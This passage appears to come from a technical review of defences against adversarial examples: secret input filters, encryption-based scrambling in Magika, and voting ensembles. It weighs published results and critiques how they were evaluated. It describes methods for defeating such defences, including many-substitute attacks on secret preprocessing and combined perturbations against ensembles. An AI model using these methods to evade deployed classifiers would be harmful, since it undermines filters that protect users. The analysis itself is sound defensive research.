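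They ran three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using seven face detectors. When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of the altered photographs escaped recognition. With different detectors, the attacks' success rate ranged from 22% to 100%. Three of the detectors crop faces in much the same way, and attacks transferred between them at least 98% of the time. The lowest rate, 22%, came from pairs such as Centerface for the attacker and OpenCV for the system.

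The resizing method hardly mattered, although the earlier calculations showed that it can determine how much of a perturbation survives. A likely reason is that the attacks included the resizing step from the start. The photographs were 1,024 pixels wide, so a perturbation had to survive shrinking to work at all, and one that survives one kind of interpolation will usually survive another.

Croft and colleagues then computed each perturbation over several detectors and resizing methods at once. For the attack called LowKey, success against the system using OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. The attacker drew the detectors from the same software library as the system, so the right one may have been among the guesses. (The paper's abstract puts the improvement at up to 27%, but the largest in its table is these 24 points.)

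They also found that a perturbation can change how an image is preprocessed. Even with a matching detector, the altered photograph produced a slightly different crop, which overlapped the original by about 93%. This noticeably weakened two of the three attacks. Colour quantisation with a fitted palette also depends on the image, so a perturbation might weaken its own effect in a similar way.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) examined how well a private version of Magika would resist attacks made on public or imitation versions. Magika is a neural network that Google uses to identify file types, and Google had already published it. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Because the study concerns files rather than images, and the attacker changes a few bytes by any amount instead of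 every pixel slightly, only the general pattern applies to filters.

An attacker with full access to the target network succeeded about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes. Success fell to 35% against a private network that differed from the attacker's only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Reading the bytes from secret positions, up to a few hundred bytes away from the usual ones, also made transfer from a single network much harder.

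The protection failed when the attacker trained many substitute networks, each using a separate guess at the secret positions, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the attack's success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first narrowed down the positions by observing the target's outputs needed less computation, but still more than for an attack on an ordinary private network.

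An attacker would need far fewer guesses for image filters. Five kinds of filter at ten strengths each would require only 50 substitutes, and Li and colleagues ran all their CIFAR-10 experiments on a laptop. Keeping the choice of filter secret would therefore probably delay a determined attacker only a little.

Nasr and colleagues responded by greatly increasing the number of possibilities an attacker would have to guess from. Their defence scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, under a secret key. Even after training 512 substitute networks with other keys, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to reach a success rate of 20%. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since random changes of that size also caused misclassifications. Gmail has adopted the defence. An attacker who obtained the private network and its key could still succeed.

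A blur shortens the perturbation, which reduces ‖Wδ‖ in the product ‖g‖ · ‖Wδ‖ · cos φ. Scrambling spreads a change to one byte over several others, so it presumably acts on the angle φ instead, making the perturbation's direction useless against a network trained with a different key. Scrambling may reduce accuracy much more on photographs, because convolutional networks rely on the relation between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys. Magika's accuracy fell sharply with more rounds of encryption, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the method would suit tasks with subtler patterns.

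### When a majority vote helps

Instead of hiding one filter, a defender can train several networks, each on images passed through a different filter, and let them vote. Li and colleagues state that the majority of three or more networks stays correct if every network classifies the clean image correctly and no allowed perturbation fools two of them at once.

In practice, some perturbations fool two networks at once, so the benefit of combining networks depends on how their errors overlap. In the invented example below, three networks each misclassify 30% of the attacked images, and networks that misclassify the same image give it the same wrong class.

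| Overlap of the errors | Images the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Never two networks on the same image | 0% |
| Independent | 21.6% |
| All three networks on the same images | 30% |
| Always exactly two networks at a time | 45% |

If three networks make errors independently, each at rate q, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. This is lower than q when q is below one half and higher when q is above it, so voting makes the error rate worse when the networks are already wrong more than half the time. At q = 70%, for example, the vote is wrong 78% of the time. The harm is smaller if the wrong networks predict different classes.

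An adaptive attacker can also look for images that fool all the networks at once. Even if three networks make quite different errors under an attack not designed against them, they may share many adversarial examples that the attack does not find.

Li and colleagues include the source network in the vote to preserve accuracy on clean images, but a transferred PGD attack fools it almost every time. Both filtered networks then have to be right to outvote it. If each is right on 65% of the images, both are right on 30% to 65% of them, or on 42% if their errors are independent. Apart from three-way ties, either filtered network alone would do at least as well against this attack as the group.

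### A vote of original, low-pass and 16-colour networks

Li and colleagues chose the two filters in this group of three networks for their weak correlation. They attacked the group with 20 steps of BPDA, using the sum of the networks' gradients, so the attacker knew every network and filter.

The researchers compared the low-pass and 16-colour group with two others, one containing three networks trained on images with Gaussian noise and one combining the original network with the high-pass and grayscale networks. The table shows the low-pass and 16-colour group's lead in percentage points when each group averages its networks' scores instead of counting votes.

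| Radius | Lead over three noise-trained networks | Lead over original, high-pass and grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| 10/255 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| 15/255 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 20/255 | 8.6 | 5.6 |

Li and colleagues read the last column as evidence that weakly correlated filters make a stronger group. But the high-pass and grayscale networks were also the two weakest individually under transfer, so their group may have done badly because its members were weak, regardless of how correlated they were. A fairer comparison would pair the low-pass filter with downsizing, because both resisted transfer well and their responses to noise were strongly correlated.

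The group also did better than an adversarially trained network at every radius tested, by 12.5 points at 10/255. Against three adversarially trained networks that averaged their scores, it did better at 10/255 and above. The adversarial training covered perturbations only up to 8/255, which favours the filtered group at larger radii. When Li and colleagues applied adversarial training to all three members of their own group, its vote was 71.5% accurate at 5/255.

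It would be surprising if three networks without adversarial training really withstood a direct attack this well. The low-pass networks of Bernhard and colleagues reached at most 11% accuracy on the same dataset at just under 8/255, even with an added constraint. The low-pass network's accuracy stopped falling beyond 5/255, which suggests that the attack was weak. A larger radius permits every perturbation that a smaller one does and more, so a strong direct attack should keep lowering accuracy towards zero.

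The summed gradient may explain this. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives that class. A network that is already fooled, with p = 0.01, therefore contributes 99 times as much as an equally sensitive one that is still correct, with p = 0.99. As a result, the attack mostly follows the gradients of networks it has already fooled. If Li and colleagues treated the low-pass filter as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient, the attack would also add fine patterns that the filter removes before they reach the network. An attack that used the filter's exact gradient and concentrated on the networks that are still correct would be a harder test.

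### Many transformations or a few that lose information?

In *ATHENA*, Meng and colleagues argue that a large group of diverse, weak defences can form a strong one. This works if the networks' errors are independent. For example, if each network misclassifies 35% of the attacked images and all the wrong networks agree on the class, a vote of three would be wrong 28% of the time and a vote of 15 only 11%. According to Liao and colleagues, a group built on 72 transformations had appeared robust even to attackers who knew all its members and its voting rule.

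Liao and colleagues tested groups of networks trained with the same 72 transformations on MNIST. The first group contained the 14 networks trained on flipped, rotated or shifted digits. Without an attack, a majority vote of these networks was right 99.7% of the time. PGD examples made on the ordinary network, which was not in the group, cut this to 33.2%. That is slightly below the average member's accuracy on these images, which the published transfer rates imply was about 34.5%. Under FGSM, the vote was right 69.4% of the time and the average member at most 65%. Voting therefore helped only when most members were right.

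They then designed two adaptive attacks. The first generates examples on the member whose examples transfer best, the network trained on digits shifted to the top left. With PGD, it lowered the vote's accuracy to 16.7%. The second combines perturbations from several members, leaving out members that are already fooled. With PGD and the two best ways of combining perturbations, it lowered accuracy to between 15% and 17%, although its perturbations were limited to about half the length.

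The second attack had its most striking effect on DeepFool, whose examples rarely transfer. DeepFool examples made on any one network left the vote at least 99% accurate, but the most effective combination reduced its accuracy to 15.7%. The combined perturbations could be about twice as long, which explains part of the drop. Still, the low transfer between each pair of members had made the group seem more secure than it was.

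Transformations that lose information did better. Liao and colleagues randomly drew groups of 14 to 56 networks trained with these transformations, five times for each size, and gave them the PGD examples from the ordinary network. Accuracy was around 50% at every size. When they added 14 of these networks to the group of flips, rotations and shifts, accuracy rose by less than 10 points, and adding more helped little. They infer that the gain comes from the lost information and depends little on the number of networks. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, supported this conclusion.

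The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because these groups were tested only against transferred attacks. An adaptive attacker doesn't need to undo the transformations, although Liao and colleagues considered adaptive attacks impossible because they can't be undone. Gradients pass back through a linear filter W by multiplication with Wᵀ, even when the filter destroys information, and BPDA gives approximate gradients for many other transformations. The 50% therefore shows only how much the transformations weaken an attack that doesn't account for them.

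The flat accuracy is good evidence that simply adding networks gives little extra protection. The networks may fail on the same images, or each may be right only about half the time, in which case combining their votes would barely help even if their errors were independent. Liao and colleagues do not report the individual accuracies needed to tell which explanation is right.

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues also found only small gains from combining transformations. Adding random crops and total variation minimisation to quilting raised accuracy under transferred FGSM from 65.5% to 66.7%. But clean accuracy rose more, from 70.1% to 72.1%, so the attack reduced accuracy by 5.4 points with the combination and 4.6 with quilting alone. Combining transformations helped more when the attacker had the networks' own gradients but didn't know about the transformations. Under DeepFool in that setting,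 accuracy was 51.5% with the combination and 44.9% with the best single transformation.

A defender can also try to train networks to differ instead of relying on fixed filters, as in the 2025 defence by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues tested a more direct version on Magika, training the public network so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private network's. This reduced transfer from the public network with little loss of accuracy. The benefit shrank as the attacker trained more substitutes by the same procedure, because changes that fooled all of them were more likely to fool the private network too.
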